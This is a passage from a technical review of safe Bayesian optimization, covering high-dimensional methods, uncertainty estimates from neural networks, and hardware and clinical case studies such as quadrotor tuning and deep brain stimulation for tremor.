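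Kirschner and colleagues reduce the problem to a series of one-dimensional searches. Their algorithm, LineBO, draws a line through the best setting so far, optimizes along it, moves to the best setting found and picks a new line. The line can follow a random direction, a single parameter or the estimated direction of steepest improvement. The safe version, SafeLineBO, runs SafeOpt on each line, where a short list of candidates is enough. A single Gaussian process over all parameters uses the readings from every line, so readings from earlier lines help certify settings on later ones as safe.

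The search along each line keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee, but SafeLineBO can miss settings that SafeOpt would reach. Kirschner and colleagues give the example of a U-shaped safe region. If the search is at the tip of one arm and the best setting is at the tip of the other, SafeOpt can get around the bend. SafeLineBO draws every line through its best setting so far, so if the bend performs worse than the first tip, it stays there.

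Random lines also make slow progress when many parameters matter. Without constraints, the bound on the remaining loss after K lines shrinks roughly as (1/K)^(2/(d − 1)), where d is the number of directions in which the function actually varies. Halving this bound takes about 6 times as many lines if d is 6, and 32 times as many if d is 11. The rate is much faster once the search is close to an optimum and the function around it is bowl-shaped.

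In simulations with up to ten parameters, the line methods found better settings than the particle swarm. They also beat SafeOpt on the two-parameter problem, the only one SafeOpt could handle. Kirschner and colleagues then tuned an X-ray laser with up to 40 parameters. Each reading takes less than a second, so hundreds of evaluations are practical.

### Additive kernels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, object that hundreds of evaluations are too many when each one takes minutes and wears out the hardware. Their algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, changes the kernel. Let zᵢ be the correlation that the squared-exponential kernel assigns to a difference in parameter i alone:

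ordinary kernel: k = z₁ z₂ … z_d

first-order additive kernel: k = z₁ + z₂ + … + z_d

Suppose two settings agree on five of six parameters and differ by three length scales in the sixth. The ordinary kernel gives them a correlation of 0.01 because it multiplies one factor per parameter, and the sixth factor is small. The additive kernel averages the six factors and gives 0.84, so a reading at one setting considerably narrows the confidence band at the other.

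This extra reach is valid only if the parameters act separately. If two controller gains are harmless alone but dangerous together, a first-order kernel can wrongly certify the combination as safe from readings of each gain alone. SafeCtrlBO therefore adds the products of the one-parameter kernels for every pair, triple and so on, up to the product for all parameters. That last product is the ordinary kernel, so the maximum information gain γ eventually grows at least as fast as before. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of expansion rounds is proportional to (β√d/ε)^d. With β = 2 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 800 for two parameters and about 14 billion for six.

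In simulations with two, six and ten parameters, none of the safe methods broke a constraint in 100 runs per function. An optimizer that ignored the constraint broke it in about 63% of its evaluations on the ten-parameter function. SafeCtrlBO and the particle swarms did better than the line methods, the opposite of what Kirschner and colleagues found. Each run had only 150 to 200 evaluations, and Wang and colleagues tuned SafeCtrlBO and the swarms by hand but left LineBO at its default values.

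They then tuned six gains of a real electric motor, running each method five times with 100 evaluations per run. The score combines fast response, small overshoot and small final error.

| Method | Best score | Violations in 500 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 11.7 | – |
| SafeLineBO, three variants | 12.2 to 14.7 | 1 to 5 (performance limit only) |
| SafeOpt with particle swarm | 21.4 | 39 |
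| StageOpt with particle swarm | 23.7 | 61 |
| SafeCtrlBO | 28.8 | 39 |

SafeCtrlBO found the best controller, but nearly 8% of its evaluations broke a limit, although none had in simulation. Wang and colleagues report that most violations were of the performance threshold and fewer were of the limit on steady-state error, the gap between the requested and the final speed. They call both limits soft and say that a third limit, on the control signal, protected the motor. But they had introduced the steady-state error limit as a safety function that keeps the motor stable. They attribute the violations partly to the choice of kernel parameters, which a user can correct only by running more evaluations.

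Fiedler and colleagues do not use the kernel to decide which settings are safe. Their algorithm LoSBO relies instead on a slope limit L and a noise limit E. Its safe set consists of balls around the tested settings, each with radius (y − E − h)/L, where y is the measured value and h is the safety threshold. LoS-GP-UCB extends LoSBO to more parameters by running an ordinary gradient search inside each ball for the highest upper confidence bound, which requires no grid. On functions of one parameter, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a sound β.

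In tests with two, six and ten parameters, Fiedler and colleagues compared it only with random search and calculated L from the true function. As with LoSBO, there is no proof that it finds a good setting. The balls also cover little of a large parameter range. In the ten-parameter case from the first table, 100 balls of radius 0.82 would fill at most 3.4% of the range.

### Compressing the settings

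If only a few combinations of parameters matter, an algorithm can search over those combinations. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) does this for problems with thousands of parameters. Its algorithm, HdSafeBO, uses an encoder to map each setting to a point with fewer coordinates and a decoder to map points back to settings. Gaussian processes then model benefit and safety in the smaller space. If the mapping preserves distances, two settings have the same correlation in both spaces, and a safety estimate in the smaller space also holds for the real setting. The estimate is wrong if the encoder places a dangerous setting next to a safe one, so Wei and colleagues advise checking the distances before the search begins.

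HdSafeBO also weakens the safety rule. It accepts a setting if the *upper* end of the confidence band is above the threshold, so in the worked example, with β = 2, it would accept x = 3, where the model has almost no information. Wei and colleagues guarantee only that each evaluation is safe with a chosen probability α. Their theorem allows the upper end only if α is below 50%, and when the upper end is two standard deviations above the prediction, α is 2.3%. For α above 50%, the algorithm has to use the lower end. Wei and colleagues defend the optimistic rule by arguing that in many applications a good share of settings is safe anyway.

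In tests on random functions of 1,000 parameters that depended on 40 combinations of those parameters, SafeOpt could not expand beyond its starting points. HdSafeBO found better settings than five other methods, and 19% of its samples broke the safety constraint, compared with 22% to 23% for the others.

The controller for a simulated arm with 55 muscles had 3,575 parameters, which a standard linear compression reduced to 325. HdSafeBO learned to rotate and hold a bottle, while the other methods made no progress in the full space and did worse than HdSafeBO in the compressed one.

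The method also chose spinal stimulation settings for a paralysed patient. Over 504 trials, three settings were unsafe, causing large leg movements but no pain or injury. The experiment hardly tested the compression, because the learned space had 16 coordinates, only one fewer than the stimulator's 17 inputs. Prior clinical knowledge had also narrowed the range of settings.

### How a neural network produces a standard deviation

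Gaussian processes become slow as readings accumulate, because the computing time grows with the cube of their number. Neural networks cope better with large data sets and many inputs, but an ordinary network returns a prediction without a standard deviation. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) lists several approximate ways to obtain one, including these:

- **Deep ensembles.** Several copies of the network start from different random weights and train separately. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is the standard deviation.
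- **Bayesian neural networks.** The method treats every weight as uncertain and draws many sets of weights that fit the data. The spread of their predictions is the standard deviation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the slow reference method for drawing the weights, and faster methods approximate it.
- **Dropout sampling.** A single trained network predicts many times, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time.
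- **Bayesian last layers.** All layers except the last stay fixed and turn each setting into a list of features φ(x). Only the weights of the last layer are uncertain.

For the first three methods, with M predictions μ₁(x), …, μ_M(x) and their average μ(x), the variance is

σ²(x) = [(μ₁(x) − μ(x))² + … + (μ_M(x) − μ(x))²] / M

For a Bayesian last layer it is

σ²(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ/σₙ² + I/s²)⁻¹ φ(x)

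where the rows of Φ are the features of the tested settings and s is the standard deviation assumed for the last-layer weights before any data. In all four cases, the certificate keeps its form, μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h, with the network's σ in place of the Gaussian process's.

Networks can also predict the measurement noise, which adds to the total uncertainty, but this prediction can be far off. In a reactor-modelling study, *Bayesian Optimized Deep Ensemble for Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a hand-tuned ensemble predicted substantial noise in noise-free data. An automatically tuned ensemble gave about a quarter of the total uncertainty. A safety margin based on the total would therefore depend heavily on how the networks were tuned.

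### When the networks agree and are wrong

The standard deviation of a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel returns to its prior value far from the data, but the members of a neural-network ensemble need not disagree there. For example, five networks might predict 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 close to the tested settings, and 1.9, 1.95, 2.0, 2.05 and 2.1 at a remote one. The average is 2 in both places, but the standard deviation is 0.24 nearby and 0.07 at the remote setting. With β = 2 and a threshold of 0, the remote setting passes the safety test by the larger margin. If all five networks extrapolate in the same wrong way, the true value there could be −1.

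Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, found that ensembles of neural networks can become more certain with less data. With few readings, separately trained networks end up with similar weights, so their predictions vary less. Adding more networks made little difference. Ordinary Bayesian optimization benchmarks rarely exceed about 600 readings, whereas ensembles often train on tens of thousands of examples. A safe search starts with even fewer readings, often only one, so its ensemble's predictions are likely to vary least when the search most needs a wide margin. *Large-Batch, Iteration-Efficient Neural Bayesian Design Optimization* (2023) reports better uncertainty estimates when the networks in an ensemble use different activation functions, the formulas that determine each unit's response.

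Bayesian neural networks avoid some of this, but their uncertainty estimates depend on other modelling choices. Li and colleagues fitted them to the same four readings and found that wider and deeper networks gave more uncertainty, while a small assumed variance for the weights made the uncertainty collapse. β = 2 can therefore give a much wider margin with one architecture than with another.

A Bayesian last layer fails when its features have the same values at two different settings. Suppose its only feature equals 1 for all x ≥ 2. One reading at x = 2, with noise variance 0.01 and s = 1, leaves a standard deviation of 0.10 there. The standard deviation is also 0.10 at x = 10, because the feature is the same, although nobody has tested any setting near it.

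The formulas for β don't cover these neural-network estimates. For a Gaussian process, the norm limit B guarantees that the error cannot exceed a known multiple of σ. Ensembles and dropout sampling have no such guarantee. If all the networks in an ensemble agree, σ is zero, and no value of β widens the band. A Bayesian last layer with fixed features is a Gaussian process, so the guarantee could apply in principle, but the features are usually trained on the same data, and the formulas assume a kernel chosen before the data are seen.

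Infinitely wide Bayesian networks are an exception because they are equivalent to Gaussian processes with a fixed kernel, so the formulas for β apply if someone can supply B. Li and colleagues found these models particularly good on problems with many parameters. On the Ackley function, a standard test problem, the infinitely wide network fitted 1,000 random points better than an ordinary Gaussian process when the function had 100 parameters, but worse when it had ten.

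Li and colleagues compared the models on Bayesian optimization without safety constraints, so their results measure how well the models guide a search, not how often their lower bounds hold. Deep ensembles did consistently worse than the other models on synthetic problems, and no model was best throughout. Li and colleagues also combined the average prediction of one model with the standard deviation of another. On problems with more parameters, the best combination used a Bayesian neural network for the average and a Gaussian process for the standard deviation. That combination would also suit a certificate, because the margin would not depend on the network's own standard deviation.

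Reports are more favourable in settings where errors do less harm. *DEBOSH* (2021) concludes that dropout sampling and deep ensembles estimate uncertainty effectively when optimizing shapes, where a bad prediction wastes a simulation. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) addresses safe imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's actions. It uses an ensemble instead of a Gaussian process because Gaussian processes require heavy computation on large data sets with many features.

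### Calibration on familiar settings

A common check on σ is to hold out some readings, train on the rest and count how often the band contains the held-out ones. Li and colleagues selected their networks' variance settings similarly, by scoring them on a random 20% of the readings. But in a safe search every reading comes from the certified region, so the check measures calibration where the algorithm already has data, while the certificate has to hold at settings beyond that data. Statisticians call this mismatch between old and new inputs distribution shift. A safe search causes it by design, because each expansion moves to settings unlike the earlier ones.

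Recalibration multiplies σ by a constant so that the band contains the hidden readings as often as it should. If the ensemble above was slightly overconfident near the data, the constant might be 1.5. At the remote setting, the standard deviation would rise from 0.07 to 0.11, and the lower end of the band would still be 1.79. If the true value there is −1, the constant would have to be at least 21 for the band to include it. Because recalibration scales every standard deviation equally, it cannot help when the ensemble's standard deviation is smallest where its error is largest.

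Distance-aware models address this by making σ grow with distance from the tested settings. Deep kernel learning, for example, places a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. Those features must preserve distances, or the model can make the same error as the Bayesian last layer at x = 10. Distance awareness prevents false confidence far from the tested settings, but it brings back the small certified regions in the first table.

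Conformal prediction sets the width of its interval from the sizes of past errors. With 99 past errors, the 95th smallest gives a 95% interval, provided the new setting is drawn the same way as the old ones. A search that picks its own next setting breaks this condition. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each past error according to how much more likely the search is to choose that setting now than when it took the reading.

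The correction needs past readings from similar settings, so the search cannot certify settings that are too unfamiliar. Suppose each of the 99 past errors has weight 1 and the new setting has weight 10. The new setting then holds 10/109, or about 9%, of the total weight. This exceeds the interval's allowed 5% miss rate, so the interval must be infinitely wide to remain valid under the shift.

### Tests in which the algorithm picks the next setting

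The relevant test for a safe search is closed-loop, meaning that the algorithm's own choices produce the data. Li and colleagues tested deep kernel learning this way, but without a safety constraint. It was relatively competitive with fully Bayesian networks but did poorly on the Ackley function, whose behaviour varies strongly across its range.

Some methods described earlier did run in a closed loop with safety constraints. Rothfuss and colleagues' learned priors come closest to the repairs above because they combine a form of calibration with distance awareness, but they need data from similar machines. Zhang and colleagues' online conformal method used Gaussian processes, not neural networks, and the ensembles of As and colleagues had no correction for overconfidence.

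A neural network can also guide a safe search without being used to certify which settings are safe. LoS-GP-UCB computes its safe set using only the slope limit and the noise limit, so a network could replace the Gaussian process in choosing the next setting without affecting the safety proof. The user still has to know the slope limit, which becomes harder to justify when dozens of parameters interact.

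## Tuning robots, machines and industrial processes

Engineers who run Bayesian optimization on real machines usually avoid the problem of many parameters by tuning only a few. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies, and the vast majority tuned fewer than ten. Only 16 of the studies used safe exploration, while 10 dealt with unknown constraints that the search could violate and 57 used the ordinary method without any extension.

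Of the 16 studies that used safe exploration, six used laboratory demonstrators such as quadrotors and pendulums. Five used industrial equipment: an electric motor, a current and voltage controller, two precision motion systems and an X-ray laser. The rest tuned two walking robots, a racing car, a soft gripper and a hockey-playing robot. None of the 17 medical studies used safe exploration, although many tested prostheses and exoskeletons on people. Published studies probably make the method look better than it is, since a search that wrecked its machine is less likely to become a paper.

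The safe studies share a common recipe. Most set β to a constant, usually 2 or 3, which gives no formal guarantee. Many also fix the kernel's settings before the search starts. The most common kernel is a Matérn kernel with short length scales:

k(x, x′) = (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r)

Here r is the distance between the settings divided by the length scale. This kernel certifies a smaller range of settings from the same data than the squared-exponential kernel does. In the worked example, a reading of 2 at x = 0 would certify settings out to ±0.61 instead of ±0.82.

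### A quadrotor with two gains

Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to use safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot. They tuned the position controller of a small commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, along one horizontal axis. The controller computes a desired pitch angle u from the position x, the target position r and the velocity v:

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂v

A proprietary on-board controller then tracks that angle. Its dynamics and delays were unknown, so nobody could calculate the best gains k₁ and k₂ in advance.

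In each evaluation, the quadrotor had to jump one metre sideways while overhead cameras recorded its motion for five seconds. The score penalized position error, unnecessary motion and control effort. The seed controller, with both gains at −0.4, was stable but performed poorly. The constraint was that no controller should score much worse than the seed. The printed formula puts the seed slightly below this threshold, presumably by mistake. The search range for both gains was −0.6 to 0.1, which deliberately included positive values certain to cause a crash.

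In 30 evaluations SafeOpt found a controller with a fast, smooth response, and no evaluation fell below the threshold. It made its first three tests close to the seed, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally tested more densely around the best gains. The measured flights took two and a half minutes in total, while trying all 10,000 listed combinations would have taken about 14 hours. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound search would have started with an unstable controller, with both gains at 0.1, where the model was least certain.

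### The crash that a second constraint prevented

The later flights by Berkenkamp and colleagues (2021) used a nonlinear controller with two different parameters: a time constant, which sets how quickly the quadrotor reacts to an error, and a damping ratio, which sets how strongly it suppresses oscillation. The seed had a time constant of 0.9 and a damping ratio of 0.8. The goal was to minimize the tracking error during the same one-metre jump.

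When the tracking error was also the only safety measure, the search moved towards ever quicker reactions, with time constants as low as 0.3. Such aggressive settings amplify measurement noise, and the quadrotor crashed. The new score lacked the penalty on control effort that had discouraged aggressive gains in the earlier flights. The tracking error was also a poor warning signal, because it jumped abruptly when the quadrotor crashed.

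Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second) on angular velocity, since a quadrotor that oscillates around its target rotates fast. The search now stopped before it broke either limit. The search found that with more damping, the quadrotor could react slightly faster at a moderate angular velocity.

The jump is hard to perform below 0.4 radians per second, so the margin to this second limit was usually under 0.1, which is also the standard deviation that the experimenters assumed for the noise. With their kernel and β = 2, the model would need about five readings of 0.1 at one setting to certify that setting as safe, unless tests at neighbouring settings helped.

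The third task was to fly a circle with a radius of one metre at 1 m/s. The seed reacted too slowly, so the quadrotor lagged behind the moving target and flew too small a circle. The average error could be at most 0.2 metres, and the limit on angular velocity was the same as before. The search improved the tracking considerably, and every tested setting was safe.

Berkenkamp and colleagues then treated the speed as a context, a condition that the optimizer does not choose, and always flew at the highest speed for which they could use the model to certify at least one setting as safe. Under their kernel, results at 1 m/s have a correlation of 0.48 with results at 1.25 m/s but only 0.03 with results at 1.8 m/s. A test at 1 m/s therefore gives almost no information about 1.8 m/s, so they had to raise the speed in stages. They reached 1.8 m/s, and the quadrotor would have exceeded the error limit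 at higher speeds. The best settings at 1.8 m/s were less aggressive than those at 1 m/s.

### A precision stage and its autotuner

The quadrotor studies don't show whether safe search improves on ordinary industrial practice. Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) compared safe search with a manufacturer's own automatic tuner in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*. They used a positioning stage for high-precision manufacturing that can return to the same position to within 0.7 micrometres.

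They tuned four gains: one for position, two for velocity and one for adding the force needed for acceleration in advance. Each test took 1.2 seconds. They limited the average position error and the strongest vibration between 140 and 1,250 hertz in the velocity error, and set β to 3. They compared three safe methods: SafeOpt with a fixed list of settings, SafeOpt with a numerical search of the continuous range, and GoOSE, which expands the safe set only toward settings the optimizer proposes.

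| Method | Tests | Time in minutes | Average position error, autotuner = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in autotuner | – | 2 | 1.00 |
| GoOSE | 100 | 18 | 0.60 |
| SafeOpt without a list | 100 | 37 | 0.44 |
| SafeOpt with a list | 50 | 253 | 2.60 |

The comparison with the fixed-list version is not quite fair, because Zagorowska and colleagues stopped that version halfway, when choosing a single test took up to 20 minutes. The final errors are averages over ten positions of the stage, but the team seems to have run only one search per method, so some of the gap between GoOSE and SafeOpt could be luck.

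One hundred tests of 1.2 seconds take two minutes, so nearly all of the 37 minutes was computation, mostly the search for expanders. On a machine this fast, a method that needs more tests but less computation could finish sooner.

Zagorowska and colleagues do not report how many tests broke a limit, or where the seed for the real stage came from. In an earlier simulation of a similar drive, with three gains, they used four seeds found with the simulation itself. Raising the number of random starting points for the numerical search from 100 to 700 reduced the share of the range that SafeOpt certified as safe from 31% to 0.3%, but the final controllers were nearly identical. Another run certified 76% of the range but stopped after two rounds and returned one of its seeds, with a cost of 20 compared with 5.7 for the others. A large certified region is therefore poor evidence that the search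 went well. The percentages also don't measure how much of the certified region was really safe.

### The same recipe with violations

Safe searches can still break limits on real hardware, as SafeCtrlBO did on the electric motor. An autonomous racing car that Wischnewski and colleagues tuned with common settings in 2019 also broke its safety limits, and its developers blamed misspecified kernel settings. According to Stenger and colleagues, the tuning used β = 2 and a Matérn kernel with short, fixed length scales, which is essentially what Berkenkamp and colleagues used for the quadrotor.

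Whether a length scale is short depends on how quickly the machine's behaviour changes with its parameters. For the first quadrotor flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a length scale of 0.05 because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain to make a large difference. They also chose cautious values for the nonlinear controller, and later reported that these had been conservative for the real system. The engineers who tuned the racing car had no comparable way to find out beforehand that their values were not cautious enough.

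Berkenkamp and colleagues decided against fitting the length scales to the readings during the search. The search determines which readings are taken, so the fitted model may be wrong and its band may miss the true function. They recommend deliberately short length scales, which preserve safety but slow the search. The slowdown depends on the number of parameters. Halving every length scale divides the region that one reading certifies as safe by 4 with two parameters and by 64 with six.

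Other vehicle engineers have avoided the problem by using a slope limit instead of the kernel to certify safety. Stenger and colleagues report that Menn and colleagues (2024) tuned a car's steering controller this way with LoSBO. They suggest that one way to estimate the limit is a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the settings.

### What made the successful cases workable

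These searches rely heavily on control theory. A standard controller is a formula with a handful of gains, whereas a neural-network controller may have thousands of weights. The formula handles the machine's motion from moment to moment, so the optimizer only needs to find a few fixed numbers. Wang and colleagues count six gains for a quadrotor's three axes, or twelve with angle control, but engineers tuned only two in the first flights and left the other axes to separate controllers. Tuning axes separately works only if they hardly affect each other.

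Even four gains are a lot for a cautious search to tune. If a reading on the quadrotor were as far above the threshold as the one in the worked example, it would certify about 0.6% of the search range. On the precision stage, with four gains, a smoother kernel and β = 3, such a reading would certify about 0.015%. A hundred of these readings on the stage would cover at most 1.5% of the range, even if their certified regions never overlapped. The search therefore succeeds only if good settings lie fairly close to the seed.

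Fast measurements make repeated tests practical. Some tests took only five seconds of flight or 1.2 seconds of motion, and readings from the SwissFEL X-ray laser were faster still. On a motor that needs three minutes per test, 100 tests take five hours.

In all these cases, the search also began from a controller that already worked. Machines usually come with one, or an engineer can calculate a slow but stable one from a rough model. Stenger and colleagues also suggest using a simulator to find a controller that tolerates many model errors, so that it is more likely to be safe on the real machine. Simulation matters more for walking robots, because even a poor controller is hard to find by hand.

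The last ingredient is a way to stop a bad run without relying on the model. In many experiments, an operator or an automatic cut-off ends the run when the machine behaves dangerously. The electric motor had a separate limit on its control signal, and the pendulum in the GoSafe tests had a backup controller. These protections work only if they act before damage occurs. On the quadrotor, the experimenters aborted the search only after the crash.

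### Machines that change during the search

Bearings wear, batteries drain and lubricants warm up, so an old reading may no longer describe the machine. SafeOpt's theorem assumes the function never changes. One remedy is to add time to the kernel, so that two readings are less correlated the further apart in time they were taken.

Suppose that in the worked example the correlation between an old reading and the machine's present behaviour falls by 5% a day. At x = 0, where the reading was 2, the lower end of the band starts at 1.78. Without a new test, it falls to 0.09 after six days and −0.06 after seven. The setting is then no longer certified as safe, although it was safe when the engineer tested it and may still be. Someone has to vouch for its safety again before tuning can continue.

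The alternative is to keep the ordinary model and delete old data when the machine seems to have changed. Stenger and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Holzapfel and colleagues that combined such resets with ideas from safe optimization on a real quadrotor whose dynamics changed over time. Deleting old data is safer than trusting it, but also removes the safety certificates that depend on it. König and colleagues (2021) instead included time in the model and tested their method on a simulated rotary drive whose damping drifted steadily.

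### Optimizing a plant when its model is wrong

Chemical plants run for long periods at nearly constant conditions. Automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows at chosen values, called set-points. Real-time optimization uses a model of the plant to recalculate the most profitable set-points every few hours or days, as prices and raw materials change. The best operating point usually lies at a limit, such as a maximum temperature, so a small error in the model can push the plant over that limit.

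Suppose a reactor earns more as its feed rate u rises, but its temperature must not exceed 160 °C. The model predicts a temperature of 100 + 20u, while the real temperature is 105 + 22u. The best feed rate according to the model is u = 3, but the real reactor would reach 171 °C at that rate.

The simplest correction is to measure the error at the current operating point and add it to the model. At u = 2 the model predicts 140 °C and the reactor is at 149 °C, so the corrected model is 109 + 20u. Optimizing with this model gives u = 2.55, where the real temperature is 161.1 °C. A second correction at that point brings the temperature down to 159.9 °C, but the reactor has already exceeded its limit.

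Correcting the slope as well would avoid the violation, but it requires data from a second operating point. With measurement noise of 1 °C, readings at feed rates 0.1 apart give a slope with a standard error of 14 °C per unit of feed, which is too large to be useful when the true slope is 22. Taking the readings 0.5 apart reduces the error to 2.8, but the plant has to run at a less profitable setting during the second test.

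Safe Bayesian optimization can instead model the unknown error with a Gaussian process, using the plant model as the prior mean. Suppose the error has a prior standard deviation of 10 °C and a length scale of 2 in feed rate, and the noise is again 1 °C. After the reading at u = 2, the upper end of the band (with β = 2) reaches 160 °C just above u = 2.35. The real temperature at 2.35 is 156.7 °C, so the first step is safe, and a reading there lets the next step go further.

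Trust-region methods limit the size of each step. If the feed rate may change by at most 0.3, the reactor moves from 2 to 2.3 and reaches 155.6 °C. The corrected model predicted a rise of 6 °C, and the actual rise was 6.6 °C. Since the prediction was roughly right, the optimizer may take a larger step next time. After a bad prediction, it would take a smaller one. A trust region limits how wrong a single step can be, but it does not guarantee that the step is safe. After another simple correction at u = 2.3, the model's optimum is u = 2.52, where the reactor is still 0.4 °C too hot. Plant operators who use trust regions therefore also need a margin below the real limit.

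Interior-point methods discourage the search from approaching the limit at all. They add a barrier term to the score, which falls without bound as the margin shrinks to zero:

score(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x) + w ln(μ(x) − βσ(x) − h)

The weight w sets the strength of the barrier. In the worked example, where the certified range ends at 0.82, the highest score lies at about x = 0.61 with w = 0.1 and at about x = 0.75 with w = 0.01. An optimizer can lower w as the model improves to approach the limit gradually. The barrier keeps every test away from the edge of the certified range, which adds a margin if the band is slightly too narrow but doesn't help if the band is badly wrong.

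Plants have few adjustable set-points and a known safe starting point, but they can't be measured as quickly as a quadrotor or a positioning stage. A large reactor can take hours to settle after each change. At eight hours per test, the 30 evaluations of the first quadrotor study would take ten days, and the raw material might change in that time, making the old readings less useful. Stenger and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian optimization ignores the time needed to change temperature, so it may keep jumping between distant settings. Local methods, which search close to the current setting, suit such plants better because they make small changes.

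There is much less hardware evidence for plants than for robots. None of the 11 industrial studies reviewed by Stenger and colleagues concerns a chemical reactor, but the review covers controller tuning and not the choice of set-points, so it could easily miss work on reactors.

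## Personalizing brain and spinal stimulation and other therapies

Like the machines that engineers have tuned safely, implanted stimulators can be adjusted in seconds and usually have a weak setting known to be harmless, which can serve as a starting point. But the number of possible settings is enormous. For a deep brain stimulator, a clinician must choose a voltage or current, a pulse frequency, a pulse width and which contacts along the electrode to use. If each contact can be negative, positive or off, four contacts allow up to 81 patterns and eight allow up to 6,561, not counting the other settings. Some commercial systems now have up to 32 contacts, according to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025), yet clinicians still mostly adjust the settings by asking patients how they feel.

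Stimulation settings that work for one patient may not work for the next. In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022) attribute the differences to disease type, tremor severity, anatomy and the exact position of the electrode, which varies even when surgeons aim at the same spot.

Too much current in the brain can immediately cause slurred speech, involuntary movements or a seizure, and spinal stimulation can be painful. Strong brain stimulation over a long period can also cause depression or mania, which a test lasting a few seconds will not reveal.

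### Spinal stimulation in rats and people

Sui and colleagues introduce the problem as helping patients with spinal cord injuries, but SafeOpt's first medical test was a simulation on data recorded from injured rats. The algorithm did not choose any stimulus that the rats received.

The data covered 351 stimulations in 126 electrode configurations, an average of fewer than three per configuration. Four numbers specified the positions of the negative and positive contacts in each configuration. The aim was to maximize muscle activity in the lower limbs, and a configuration counted as unsafe if the muscle response fell below a threshold.

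Each algorithm made up to 300 choices. The ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule soon violated the safety threshold, while SafeOpt and the simpler SAFE-UCB explored a large part of the safely reachable set. The average muscle response was about the same for the two safe methods and clearly lower for the ordinary rule, which tried several unsafe configurations.

This test was easier than treating a patient in two ways. Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations, which a clinician would not have for a new patient. They also measured safety only by muscle activity, reasoning that bad configurations hinder rehabilitation and are often painful. A configuration that caused a strong but painful contraction would have counted as both safe and good.

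Researchers have since searched for spinal stimulation settings in people, as in Wei and colleagues' trials with a paralysed patient. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues instead asked participants which stimulation patterns they preferred and used the answers to find the best pattern for each person.

Preferences are easier to give than scores, but they don't show whether a setting is safe. A patient who prefers setting A to setting B may find both painful. A safe search therefore also needs feedback on whether the stimulation is tolerable, which StageOpt can collect in its first stage.

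### Tuning against tremor

Sarikhani and colleagues tested safe Bayesian optimization on 15 people with deep brain stimulators, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. All had received their implants at least six months earlier, so each already had a setting that clinicians had worked out, which served as the comparison. The patients stopped taking their tremor or Parkinson's medication at least 12 hours before the session.

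After every change of setting, the software waited ten seconds. The patient then performed two short tasks, such as holding the arms out, while a smartwatch recorded the shaking. A classifier converted the recording into a tremor score from 0 to 4, which agreed fairly well with a clinician's scores (r² = 0.69). Patients also rated any side effect from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The search minimized

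score = change in tremor + penalty

with a penalty of 0 for no side effect, 1 for a mild one, 4 for a moderate one and 5 for a severe one. A setting that reduced tremor by two points but caused mild tingling scored −1, the same as a setting that reduced it by one point with no side effect.

The optimizer could choose among four contact configurations and change the voltage in steps of 0.2 V. Pulse width and frequency stayed at each patient's usual values. If none of the four configurations worked well enough, the software suggested four more complex ones, following rules that clinicians use.

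In the first phase of the study, a neurologist determined the highest tolerable voltage for each configuration, and ordinary Bayesian optimization searched below these limits. In the second phase, the algorithm had to find the limits itself, up to a ceiling of 5 V. It used a version of SafeOpt that certifies settings from the confidence band alone, starting with 1 V on each of the four contacts. A separate Gaussian process for each configuration predicted the side-effect rating. The algorithm certified a setting if the upper end of its confidence band was below 3, so moderate side effects did not count as violations.

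Because this version enlarges the safe set aggressively, Sarikhani and colleagues also limited each voltage increase. With a single active contact, the limit was 1 V if the patient had reported no side effects in that configuration and 0.5 V after a mild one. After a moderate or severe side effect, the voltage could not rise further.

| Result | Clinician set the limits | Algorithm learned the limits |
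|---|---|---|
| Patients (two took part in both phases) | 10 | 7 |
| Average number of settings tested | 15.1 | 17.7 |
| Patients who preferred the automated setting | 2 | 3 |
| Patients who preferred their clinical setting | 3 | 1 |
| Patients with no preference | 5 | 3 |

In both phases, the best automated setting reduced tremor about as much as the clinical setting. An earlier automated grid search by the same research group needed 25.2 tests on average, though in different patients.

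With groups this small, only a large difference in tremor would have been statistically significant. The patients and the examiner also knew which setting was active during the final comparison. The difference of 2.6 tests between the phases probably overstates how many extra tests learning the limits requires, because the 15.1 tests do not seem to include those the neurologist needed to find the limits. Sarikhani and colleagues describe the method as safe, but they don't report in the text how many of the tested settings caused moderate or severe side effects.

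Two patients had worse tremor with the automated setting than with their clinical one. Sarikhani and colleagues think this was because those patients shook most when writing or drawing spirals, and the session included neither task.

Other groups have adapted the same idea for deep brain stimulation. Because clinicians can need months of trial and error to find good settings, Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024) developed a Bayesian optimization algorithm with safety constraints in *SAFE-OPT*. In *Multidimensional Bayesian Estimation for Deep Brain Stimulation Using the SafeOpt Algorithm*, Cooper and Netoff (2022) tested their method on a simulated cost function designed to be biologically plausible. They hope to treat symptoms such as walking difficulties, which often respond poorly to stimulation, perhaps because clinicians usually choose settings to relieve other symptoms.

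### Weak effects push the search to the edges

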